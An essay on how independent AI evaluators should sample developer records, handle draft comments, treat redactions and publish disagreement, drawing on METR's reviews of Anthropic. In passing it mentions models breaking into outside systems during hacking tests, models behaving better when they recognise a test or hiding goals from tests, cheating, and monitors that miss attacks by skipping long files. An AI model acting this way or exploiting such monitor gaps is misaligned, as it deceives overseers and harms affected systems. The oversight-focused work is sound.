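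METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports, based on the questionnaire and correspondence with Anthropic, that four of the five employees ended up answering "unlikely". The fifth never answered directly, and Anthropic had counted that missing response as a "no". The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 49% chance. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could have nudged people towards low answers. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the company's conversations with them.

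METR also disagreed with Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that progress could become dangerously fast if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. It published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the original. If an evaluator publishes only the updated version, readers can't see what the developer first got wrong.

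METR saw less of Anthropic's internal material for its October 2026 review than it had seen a year earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could veto the review, as it could in May, but it made no redactions either time.

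For its two reports of 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and no longer had to start from the company's own argument. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently to collect and analyse data. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

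METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff said this came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting this possibility.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reader with only the public report could not have established this.

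METR's view of what might slow further progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power, changed several times as it received more detail, so it was not confident in its final assessment. If it had stopped after an earlier round, it might have published a different view. METR's greater access also came with far heavier redactions than in 2025.

### Drawing a sample

An evaluator can depend less on what staff choose to show it by choosing some records itself. Suppose the developer in the June example hands over an archive that supposedly contains all its agents' sessions. The evaluator can't tell from the archive alone whether any are missing. It needs another list made for a different purpose, such as billing records for the computers the agents ran on. It picks 100 sessions at random from the billing records, looks for them in the archive, and finds all 100.

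If a share p of sessions is missing from the archive, the probability of finding all 100 randomly picked sessions is (1 − p)^100. For p = 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 0.048, so an archive missing at least 3% of its sessions would pass the test less than one time in 20. If the evaluator finds all 100, they can say with about 95% confidence that less than 3% of sessions are missing.

The check can't show that nothing is missing. If 1% of sessions were missing, the archive would still pass a check of 100 sessions 37% of the time. If a fraction p is missing, the probability of passing a check of n sessions is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3, so the upper limit on the missing fraction, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 sessions. If one of the original 100 had been missing, the limit would have risen to about 4.7%, and the evaluator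 would have needed to ask what happened to that session.

Even a limit of 3% leaves room for a serious omission. If the developer's agents ran 200,000 sessions, 3% is 6,000. If someone deleted only the five worst, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.25% chance of including any of them. The evaluator should also check every session of the kinds most likely to matter, such as those a human had to stop. This is especially important after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, when a single missing session could explain what happened.

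The calculation fails if the developer picks the 100 sessions. A developer that has lost half its sessions can still pick 100 from the half it kept, so the archive passes whatever the value of p. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who has to find 100 examples quickly will probably take them from the archive, where they are easy to find. The developer should also hand over the archive before it learns which sessions the evaluator has picked, or it could restore the missing ones.

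The list the evaluator samples from also has to be complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR. An evaluator sampling only from the 141,000 would have missed the fourth incident even after reading every transcript.

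Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. An outside evaluator could check this result by examining a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the scan did not flag, and another of those that Claude cleared. The second sample would be useful because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models.

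### Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

Sampling helps only if the developer provides the records. An evaluator that reports only the problems it finds gives the developer a reason to withhold evidence. Suppose the evaluator reviews five claims about monitoring, receives enough evidence to check three, and finds that all three hold up. It could truthfully write that it found no problems. If it instead writes that three claims are supported and two are not established, the developer can't get a favourable result on those two by withholding the evidence.

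The evaluator should decide what evidence each claim needs before asking for any, and tell the developer what it will write if the evidence doesn't arrive. Because both sides knew the rule in advance, the verdict is harder to dismiss as retaliation. In the report, the evaluator should name the missing evidence and state whether the developer refused to share it, lost it or never collected it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want each finding to include what the review excluded and how this limits the conclusion.

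METR's May review is a useful example because METR graded the quality of Anthropic's argument separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion. It could therefore accept the conclusion and still call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of METR's own evidence was that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have requested much more information, and might have judged some problems serious enough to disagree with the conclusion. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that a company uses only internally.

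The finding also needs consequences. If a developer's safety policy requires extra precautions only once somebody proves a model is dangerous, the developer can still benefit from withholding the proof. The policy could instead require the precautions unless the evidence rules out the danger. Under that rule, METR's conclusion in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold would have been enough to require the precautions.

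An evaluator could overuse this finding, since some evidence is always missing. In 2025 METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence was complete by asking whether a small amount of additional information could have significantly changed METR's opinion, which is a sensible limit on when to use the finding. The evaluator should also say when the developer had a good reason to withhold something, so that readers don't treat every gap as a sign of guilt. But the verdict should stay the same, because a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't make the claim better supported.

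## Reviewing the draft: telling factual correction from control

An evaluator usually lets the developer read a draft of its report before publishing. The developer knows its own systems best, so it will probably find real mistakes. It will also find sentences it dislikes, and it may call those errors too. The evaluator can't tell the two apart by guessing at motives, because a company can have a selfish reason for pointing out a real mistake.

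### A test for factual corrections

A comment is a factual correction if it identifies a specific statement, includes evidence the evaluator can check, and is one the evaluator would accept whichever way it changed the result.

Suppose an evaluator writes in its draft that a model deleted a user's files without being asked in 8 of 50 trials. The developer replies that the user did ask in trial 31, and cites the line in the transcript. The evaluator finds the request in the transcript and changes the figure to 7. It would have changed the figure to 9 just as readily if someone had pointed out a deletion it had missed.

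If the developer had written instead that the section on deletions "overstates the problem", the evaluator would have had no specific fact to check. It could only have kept rewriting the section until the developer stopped objecting, which would have given the developer editorial control. The complaint might still be right, but it is about how to interpret the evidence.

This part of the test is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what the evaluator would have done with the opposite comment. As a safeguard, the evaluator can decide whether to accept a comment before working out its effect on the result. For example, a colleague who hasn't read the draft could look at the transcript of trial 31 and judge whether the user asked for the deletion. The evaluator can also turn the comment into a rule, such as "a deletion counts only if nobody asked for it", and apply it to all 50 trials.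 This may reveal errors that the developer didn't mention, including some whose correction makes the model look worse.

A comment that passes the test justifies correcting only the statement it addresses. If the correction weakens a conclusion, the evaluator decides how much to change the conclusion.

### Comments that are hard to classify

Developers often object that a draft leaves out context. Suppose the evaluator reports that a monitoring program missed 9 of 30 simulated attacks, and the developer shows that a second program caught 6 of those 9. The original statement is true, but many readers would think that all 9 attacks would have gone unnoticed. The evaluator should keep the finding and add the second program's result. Context belongs in the report if readers would otherwise misunderstand the finding. That includes context that makes the finding worse, for instance that nobody was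 on duty to read the second program's alerts. The evaluator doesn't need to add every fact that flatters the company, such as how much it spends on monitoring.

The developer may also reply that it has since fixed the problem. The draft is still accurate about what the evaluator examined, so this isn't a factual correction. In the updated version of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, METR dropped two criticisms, one significant and one minor, that it expected Anthropic's revisions to resolve. It listed them in an appendix with its reasons, so readers could see that it had not withdrawn them as mistaken. An evaluator that publishes a single report could keep the finding, give the date of the fix and say whether it has tested the fix.

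A dispute over a definition can look like a dispute over facts. Suppose the draft lists 14 "unauthorised actions" by an agent, and the developer shows that the agent's settings permitted five of them. If the evaluator had defined unauthorised actions as those the settings forbade, the right number is nine and the developer's comment is a factual correction. If the evaluator had defined them as actions the user hadn't requested, the settings are irrelevant and the number stays at 14, though "unrequested" would be a clearer word. If the evaluator never wrote down a definition, it should admit this and report both numbers, because it would now be choosing a definition already knowing the result.

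Complaints about "misleading" emphasis are harder to assess because every sentence may be accurate. The evaluator can ask the developer what false belief a reader would form. The developer might say that readers will think the model lied in ordinary use, when the evaluator had instructed it to succeed at any cost. The evaluator can check that against its own instructions, and should mention them next to the finding. If the developer can't name a false belief, it probably just dislikes how prominently the report presents a true finding. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may face pressure to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. The report should include the incident and state that it caused no harm.

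Finally, a developer may say that a figure is wrong but that the evidence is too confidential to share. Often it can still show the evidence to somebody. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see especially sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If those people can check the evidence, the comment can pass the test even though the public will never see it. If nobody at the evaluator can check it, the figure should stay, because otherwise a developer could change any number by calling its evidence confidential. The report should note that the developer disputes the figure and gave no evidence the evaluator could examine.

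### A procedure for handling comments

An evaluator that handles comments through calls and messages may later be unable to say why a sentence changed. A written procedure avoids this, and could work as follows:

1. The evaluator keeps a dated copy of the draft and sends the developer another, together with as many of the underlying records as it can share without exposing secret test items.
2. The developer has a fixed period, such as ten working days, to comment in writing.
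3. For each comment, the developer names the statement and attaches its evidence. It also says whether it is raising an error of fact, missing context, a different interpretation, a matter of wording or a confidentiality concern.
4. The evaluator checks the evidence, then records its decision and the reason, if possible before recalculating anything.
5. The evaluator publishes a note of all material changes, meaning those that affect a main figure, a conclusion or how confident a reader should be in either.

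The developer will sometimes put a comment in the wrong category, and the evaluator can move it. For example, if the developer calls a sentence factually incorrect because it is alarmist, the comment belongs under wording.

A single deadline suits a short report, but for a longer review the evaluator could share its findings in stages. In the spring review, METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two near-final versions on 27 April, and published on 8 May. Starting with the list lets the two sides sort out the facts before they argue about how the report presents them. But every extra round gives the developer another chance to ask for the same change, so after the main comment period the evaluator could limit further comments to passages that have changed.

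Some disagreements will remain. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration or another escalation process that doesn't significantly delay the audit. An arbitrator could reasonably decide whether the developer met a deadline or whether the contract entitled the evaluator to a document. An arbitrator should not decide what the report concludes, because the evaluator would then be signing somebody else's judgment. The evaluator can instead publish its own conclusion and note that the developer disagrees.

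Recording all this takes time, and a small organisation might receive 80 comments on one draft. It can deal with spelling, job titles and similar details as a group, and should focus on comments that could change what a reader believes.

### How American government auditors handle comments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets standards for auditors of federal, state and local government programmes, including rules for comments from the officials whose work the auditors examined. The current revision, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), covers performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

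Auditors must ask the audited organization's officials for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, and for what they plan to do about them. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* explains that this helps to make a report "fair, complete, and objective". Officials can therefore comment on more than factual accuracy, and GAO protects the auditors' independence by controlling how comments are handled once they arrive.

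If a comment conflicts with the draft, the auditors evaluate whether it is valid. They change the report if the comment is valid and supported by sufficient, appropriate evidence. If they disagree with it, they explain why in the report. They also include the officials' written comments, or a summary of them, so readers can compare the objection with the answer. If officials refuse to comment or can't do so within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish anyway and state that they received no comments. Under a contract that requires the developer's written approval, however, the developer can block a report by not responding.

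GAO prefers written comments but accepts spoken ones, for instance when a deadline is close or nobody expects a major disagreement. The auditors summarize the spoken comments, let the officials check the summary for accuracy and include it in the report. AI evaluators would do well to handle spoken comments the same way, because people who have worked together for weeks tend to settle things in conversation. A request to "tone this down a little" is also easier to make on a call than in a document that the public might read.

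GAO's rules are less demanding than the procedure above on technical comments, which concern points of fact or editing and don't address substantive issues such as methodology, findings or conclusions. Auditors may disclose that they received such comments, but they don't have to. This is sensible for a misspelt name, but in an AI evaluation a small point of fact can change the main result. A comment that four tasks were broken sounds technical, but it changes a finding, so the evaluator should disclose it. The rules on comments also don't require auditors to publish what they had written before they accepted a comment, a gap that a note of material changes would fill.

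Some mistakes will be found only after publication, especially if the developer had only a few days to comment. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* requires auditors who discover that they lacked sufficient evidence for a published finding to tell the known users of the report. They must also take the report off their website, post a notice of its removal, and decide whether more work would allow them to reissue it. SecureBio follows a simpler rule and publishes errata when it discovers an error or changes its opinion. An evaluator with such a policy can also resist a developer's repeated requests for more time in case a mistake remains.

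### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in 40 programs. The evaluator writes in its draft that the model succeeded on 12 of the programs (30%).

The developer replies that four of the failed tasks were broken and attaches the logs. In each case the target program crashed before the model could connect to it, so no model could have succeeded. The evaluator confirms this by starting the four programs itself. It then checks the other 36 tasks, including those the model solved, and finds that they all ran properly. It can't repair the four broken programs in time, so it excludes those tasks, and the result becomes 12 of 36 (33%). The developer's comment passes the test because the evaluator would also have removed the four tasks if the scoring software had counted the crashes as successes, which would have lowered the result to 8 of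 36 (22%).

While reading the logs, the evaluator notices that its own harness stopped each attempt after 20 minutes, although its protocol allowed 60. It reruns the tasks with the correct limit, and the model solves 18 of 36 (50%).

The evaluator has to rerun all 36 tasks, even though repeating only the 24 failures would save money. A model's performance varies from one run to the next. Suppose it had a one-in-three chance of solving each task on each run. Repeating the 24 failures would then produce about eight new successes, for a total of 20 out of 36 (56%), even if the evaluator had changed nothing. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it would always push the score up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who find a fault to consider rerunning the affected parts of a test, and here the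 time limit affected every task.

If the developer had seen the draft and then asked for a 90-minute limit, it would have been asking for a different test. The evaluator could run that test as well, but the original result would not have been an error.

Next, the developer objects to the sentence "The model can break into real-world software without help" and proposes "The model shows early promise on some security exercises". The evaluator had written all the programs for the test, so "real-world" is wrong and must be removed. The developer's replacement is worse, since a reader would not guess from "some" that the model had solved half the tasks. The evaluator instead writes "Without human help, the model exploited flaws in 18 of 36 programs written for this test", which gives both sides little reason to argue over adjectives.

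Finally, the developer asks the evaluator to adopt its scoring method. The evaluator gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. The developer counts a task as solved only if at least two attempts work, which would give 11 of 36 (31%). Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. One success in three is enough for an attacker who can try again, while a customer may care more about reliability. The evaluator set out to measure what an attacker could do, so it keeps its own method for the main result. It can also report the developer's figure, as long as it says that the developer proposed the method after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria for success, without having to accept the company's.

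The published note could look like this:

| Issue | Who raised it | What the evaluator did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | | | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Four target programs crashed | Developer | Left out the four tasks | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Time limit of 20 minutes, not 60 | Evaluator | Reran all 36 tasks | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| "Real-world software" | Developer | Described the programs accurately | No change |
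| "Early promise" | Developer | Declined, because it would understate the result | No change |
| Two successes needed in three attempts | Developer | Declined for the main result, but reported the figure | 11 of 36 (31%) on this method |

The report should also explain how much the missing tasks could matter. If all 40 programs had worked, the model would have solved between 18 (45%) and 22 (55%) of them. The small number of tasks adds uncertainty too. If the 36 tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from roughly 35% to 65%. If the developer had promised extra precautions for any model that solves at least half the tasks, the evaluator should say that the model met that threshold but could easily have fallen below it on a different set of tasks.

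### How true corrections can bias a result

In that example, the developer reported a fault that raised a score it presumably wanted to be low. An evaluator can't count on this. A developer can distort a result without saying anything untrue by reporting only the errors it wants fixed.

Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks. The evaluator wrongly marks five failures as solved and five successes as failed, so the errors cancel out and the draft gives the correct score of 50. The developer wants a lower danger score, so it reports only the five tasks wrongly marked as solved, with proof for each. Every comment passes the test for a factual correction, and the evaluator accepts them all. The published score is 45, which is less accurate than the draft even though five errors have been fixed. A developer that wanted to advertise a capable model could report the other five errors instead and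 get 55.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly marks *a* tasks as solved and *b* tasks as failed. The draft's count of solved tasks is then too high by *a* − *b*. If the developer reports every task wrongly marked as solved but none wrongly marked as failed, the corrected count is too low by *b*. The correction therefore brings the count closer to the truth only if *a* is more than twice *b*. For example, with 12 tasks wrongly marked as solved and five wrongly marked as failed, the count goes from seven too high to five too low.

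The evaluator should accept true corrections, since rejecting them would mean publishing figures it knows are wrong. Before publishing, it should also look for errors in the other direction. It can recheck every task if there are only 100. If there are 2,000, it could recheck a random 100 of those marked solved and a random 100 of those marked failed, then use the error rate in each group to estimate the true score.

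A check for marking errors has to account for how many tasks were marked as successes and how many as failures. Suppose a model appears to solve 100 of 1,000 difficult tasks, and the evaluator has marked 10% of each group wrongly. Ten of the apparent successes are really failures, and 90 of the 900 apparent failures are really successes, so the true score is 180. A developer that reported only the ten false successes would lower the published score from 100 to 90. When a model seems to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, most of the marking errors may well be among the apparent failures, where a developer that wants a low score has the least reason to look.

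Evaluators can introduce the same bias on their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science particularly recommends checking transcripts of failed runs for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. Fixing these mostly raises the score. The network also suggests using automated scanners to detect cheating by models, and finding it mostly lowers the score. An evaluator with time for only one of these checks will tend to move the result in one direction. The network also advises investigating large differences between the evaluator's scores and the developer's published ones. This is a good way to discover that a model isn't running properly, but an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will gradually come to agree with the developer.

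Anthropic's survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher is an example of one-sided checking. Anthropic followed up with only the five of 16 participants whose answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue, but worried that employees would feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire.

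Asking only five of the 16 employees to explain their answers would be a problem even without any pressure. If some employees misread the question in a way that made the threshold seem easier, others may have misread it in the opposite way, and nobody asked the remaining 11. Anthropic could have asked all 16, or a random few from each group. At the comment stage, an evaluator can similarly ask the developer to state which records it searched. A developer that read only the transcripts of solved tasks has done nothing wrong if it says so, because the evaluator then knows to read the rest. A developer that read everything and reported only the errors that suited it would have to lie to hide this.

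### Comments on tone and interpretation

An evaluator could avoid a lot of pressure by accepting only factual corrections. It would never have to wonder whether it had softened a sentence to please the developer, and the developer could still publish its own views.

Evaluators can misinterpret accurate data, and the developer may be the only one able to notice before publication. Suppose an evaluator sees that alerts from a monitoring program fell by half in a month and concludes that the agents are behaving better. An engineer at the company might know that it had raised the threshold for an alert. The Frontier Model Forum argues that repeated feedback between reviewers and developers helps clarify complex points when reviewers assess a company's whole safety argument. The Forum represents developers, who benefit from more chances to comment. But GAO also wants the organisation under review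 to be able to respond to conclusions, as do Brundage and colleagues, and both have less to gain from such a response.

A ban on comments about interpretation would be hard to enforce. A developer that may only correct facts has an incentive to present its interpretation as a fact, and the evaluator would then have to argue about which comments are factual. It is better for the developer to write openly, "the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion from this figure, because...", and for the evaluator to answer the argument.

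Developers have a weaker case when they comment on tone, because usually no evidence could settle whether "serious" should be "notable". The exception is wording that implies a factual claim. "The company refused to provide the logs" is unfair if the evaluator asked for them the day before its deadline, and the developer can prove that with an email. When only tone is at stake, the evaluator will be inclined to give way on a single word, since refusing would lose some goodwill and the change hardly seems to matter. But 30 such changes may alter the impression the report leaves, even though none of them was material enough to disclose.

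This resembles the five errors that the developer chose to report. The developer asks for gentler wording, and it is nobody's job to ask for harsher wording. METR's decision to leave some weak but unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report* was reasonable if it applied the same standard to flattering claims, but readers can't tell whether it did.

Practice varies even within one organisation. METR reported no change of tone after OpenAI reviewed its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but in its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) disclosed that it had edited structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. This is much better than not disclosing the edits, but readers can't tell from it how much the tone changed or in which direction.

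An evaluator should probably accept the developer's written comments on its interpretation and answer the important ones in the report. It should change the tone only when the developer can name something false that the wording implies. It could also ask a colleague who has had no contact with the developer to read the draft and point out where the wording is too gentle for the evidence. If the evaluator still makes many small wording changes, it could publish the old and new versions of a few of the largest, provided the old ones contain nothing confidential.

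## Removing confidential material and publishing disagreement

A developer that can't persuade an evaluator to change a finding may still be able to keep it from the public by calling it confidential. Evaluators do have to remove some material from their reports, and the developer often knows best what that is. The evaluator therefore needs a way to tell whether material is confidential or only embarrassing to the developer, and a place to publish any disagreements that remain.

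### Which reasons justify a removal

Most legitimate redactions rest on one of five grounds, and a developer can stretch each of them to cover a finding it dislikes.

| Ground | A proper use | A stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A flaw that nobody has fixed yet | How long the company left an old flaw open |
| Dangerous technical detail | A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen | How often such prompts worked |
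| Trade secrets | A training method that rivals don't know | The model's failure rate |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice about an incident | The date and cause of the incident |
| Third parties' information | A customer's conversations with the model | The fact that a customer suffered harm |

Legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and its lawyers. A company that shows them to an outsider may lose the protection, so it has good reason to be careful. But privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, and a developer shouldn't be able to hide an incident by having its lawyers run the investigation.

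To separate legitimate grounds for removing a passage from embarrassment, the evaluator can ask what harm publication would do. The harm has to come from somebody using the information, for instance to copy a method or break into a server. If the only harm is that readers would think less of the developer, the passage should stay. The evaluator can also ask whether the developer would withhold the same kind of fact if it were flattering. A developer that advertises that its monitoring catches 98% of attacks can't reasonably call the catch rate confidential when an evaluator measures 65%.

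In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed a redaction rule for embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, the developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors work alongside the bank's staff.

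The rule forbids the most obvious abuse, but "commercially sensitive" is so broad that it could cover nearly any bad result, since bad results can drive away customers. A developer that wants to remove one can therefore usually claim that it is commercially sensitive. A contract could close this gap by limiting the category to information that a competitor could use to build or sell a product. It could also let the developer remove details but not the finding they support. The comparison with banking is limited too, because publication matters less when supervisors report to an authority that can act on what they find, and AI evaluators often have no such authority to report to.

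SecureBio also refuses to let developers hide unfavourable findings, but it accepts fewer grounds for removal. It withholds only dangerous material and protected intellectual property, which is a narrower category than commercially sensitive information. To decide what is dangerous, it checks a reference list called the BioTIER refusal set, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. A developer can point out its confidential business information, but it can't decide alone that a biological result is too dangerous to publish.

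METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some evidence of how a developer redacts in practice. METR read the full text and judged what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It considered what kind of material was missing, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether the removals balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. METR (2025) found the redactions in the first report justified on balance and accurately marked.

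The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and taught the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

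This is reassuring about those five passages. But Anthropic also told METR things in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR did not review whether each of them belonged there. When a developer writes its own report, it can simply leave a fact out, so there is no redaction for anyone to mark or judge.

### What a redaction summary statement covers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* includes a short redaction summary near the top. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies had anything removed that was "important to our conclusions". This statement is unqualified, and METR would have qualified it if the companies had removed something METR considered important enough. Financial auditors likewise call an opinion "qualified" if it contains a reservation and "unqualified" if it does not.

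The statement is useful because a reader can't tell from a gap whether the missing text was a job title or the main result. It also takes little effort to write and reveals no secrets. But METR decides what is important, and describes this as a subjective judgment. For example, it did not qualify the statement even though the companies had removed supporting details without marking the gaps.

An unqualified statement also doesn't cover facts that the developer never showed the evaluator. It covers the evaluator's conclusions but not other questions a reader may have, such as which company monitors its agents worst. And it doesn't show how much is missing.

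A more basic difficulty is that readers can't see all the evidence the evaluator saw. The evaluator has read the removed passage and reaches the same conclusion whether or not it is published, but readers need to know whether the remaining text is enough to support that conclusion. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the redactions left METR's conclusions in place but removed most of the best evidence for them. An evaluator should therefore say whether it relied on the missing material and whether the published evidence alone would justify the conclusion. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo discuss both.

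Small removals can also add up. If a conclusion rests on six observations and any three would convince a careful reader, too few remain once a developer removes four. No single removal looks important when compared with the full draft, so the evaluator has to judge all the removals together.

A fuller statement could still be short: "The developer removed 11 passages, seven for security and four as trade secrets. We disputed two, one of which was important to our conclusion about monitoring." The contract should bar the developer from redacting this statement, since a company could otherwise remove important evidence and hide that it had done so.

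### Ways to remove less

Often only a few words in a passage are sensitive. Take a draft that reads, "The monitor read 12% of sessions and missed 14 of 40 simulated attacks because it skips files longer than 8,000 words." The developer objects that rivals could work out its computing budget from the first figure, and that an attacker could use the length limit to hide. Both objections are reasonable. The public might then read one of the following:

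| Treatment | Published text |
|---|---|
| Unmarked removal | The monitor missed some simulated attacks. |
| Marked removal | The monitor read (figure removed: trade secret) of sessions and missed 14 of 40 simulated attacks because (reason removed: security). |
| Paraphrase | The monitor read less than a quarter of sessions and missed 14 of 40 simulated attacks because it skips some files. |

The paraphrase is the best of these for the reader. It keeps the result and roughly how bad the coverage was, and an attacker learns little from it. But the developer may bargain over the wording, and "less than a quarter" may become "a portion". The evaluator should write the paraphrase itself and ask the developer only whether it still reveals the secret.

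Marking every removal makes it harder to hide how much is missing, and giving a reason for each lets others challenge it. Marking works well when no safe paraphrase exists. However, the position and length of a gap can reveal part of what was removed, and in a report about several companies a mark might identify a company that was meant to stay anonymous. In such cases the evaluator can instead publish a list of the types of material removed. Lucas Sato of METR did this for METR's report on GPT-5 in a comment on LessWrong. METR had removed details and exact wording from its assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. More people would have seen the list if METR had included it in the report.

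A trusted reader can see the full report and check that the public version is fair. METR did this for Anthropic's risk reports, and another evaluator could do it for METR's. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator. This serves a different purpose, because those readers can also act on it. Either way, the trusted reader should publish at least a sentence saying whether the redactions followed the agreed rules, because otherwise the public has to trust one more person who has seen the evidence and can't discuss it.

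When the evaluator and developer can't agree about a passage, they may need an outside arbiter to read it in confidence and decide whether it falls under one of the agreed grounds for removal. The developer should have to make the case for removal, since it is the one asking. The passage should stay out until the arbiter decides, because a training method or instructions for making a weapon can't be made secret again once published. The evaluator should be free to publish everything else on time, with a note that one passage is in dispute, so that the developer can't use the dispute to delay the report. The arbiter would need to understand the technology and have no business with either side, and few people in such a small field meet both conditions.

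### How much of the method to publish

Evaluators also have confidential information of their own. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department of innovation, science and economic development (ISED), recommends being as open as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the test's purpose, how they ran it, which version and settings of the model they tested, how uncertain the results are and any conflicts of interest. With this information, other people can repeat the test, find faults in it and tell whether it applies to their own situation. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 300 attempts may be safe enough for ordinary users, but not when someone is willing to try 300 times.

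This openness can conflict with confidentiality. A model's settings and the software around it are part of the method but may also be the developer's trade secrets. If the evaluator can't publish them, it should at least say which settings are missing and whether changing them affected the score.

ISED makes exceptions for dangerous data, methods of getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. The evaluator can still explain how it built and checked a dangerous dataset, and perhaps include harmless made-up examples. The developer or a government institute needs the working attacks to fix the problem, so the evaluator can send them privately. Withholding a small share of the test questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar questions and train on those. ISED argues that the evaluator must withhold a large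 proportion to reduce this risk substantially.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes what evaluators should share as an open question, because publishing a method can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. It expects less conflict between openness and safety when the ability is harmless. Evaluators should probably decide separately whether to publish each part of a method, because a scoring rule, for example, is rarely dangerous to release even when the questions are.

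### Publishing the developer's reply

If the developer still disagrees after the evaluator has considered its comments, the report should include its objection, preferably directly after the finding, because few people will look for it in an appendix. For example, an evaluator might report that staff reviewed only 60 of 100 sampled alerts within a day, and the developer might reply that most of the other 40 were duplicates. The evaluator checks, finds 11 duplicates, and prints that figure under the reply, so readers can see that the developer's explanation covers only about a quarter of the 40 alerts.

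The developer should write the reply, and the evaluator should edit it only to remove dangerous or confidential details. The reply should have a word limit so that it doesn't obscure the finding. The evaluator should have one chance to respond to the reply's factual claims and should label any it couldn't check, because the reply could otherwise add untested claims to an independent report. A late reply can go into a later version of the report.

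Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which of the evaluator's recommendations it will adopt, when, and why it rejects the others, and then to report regularly on its progress. This commits the company to more than a general statement welcoming the findings. If the evaluator also publishes its own account, readers can compare the two. Such a comparison revealed the two different counts of adopted recommendations in the gpt-oss review.

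METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is this section's most detailed published example of an evaluator disagreeing with a developer. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own harmful actions was very low but not negligible. It graded each of its objections to Anthropic's supporting claims as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much the objection threatened that conclusion, and it graded none as critical. Its two main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognises a test and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from its tests.

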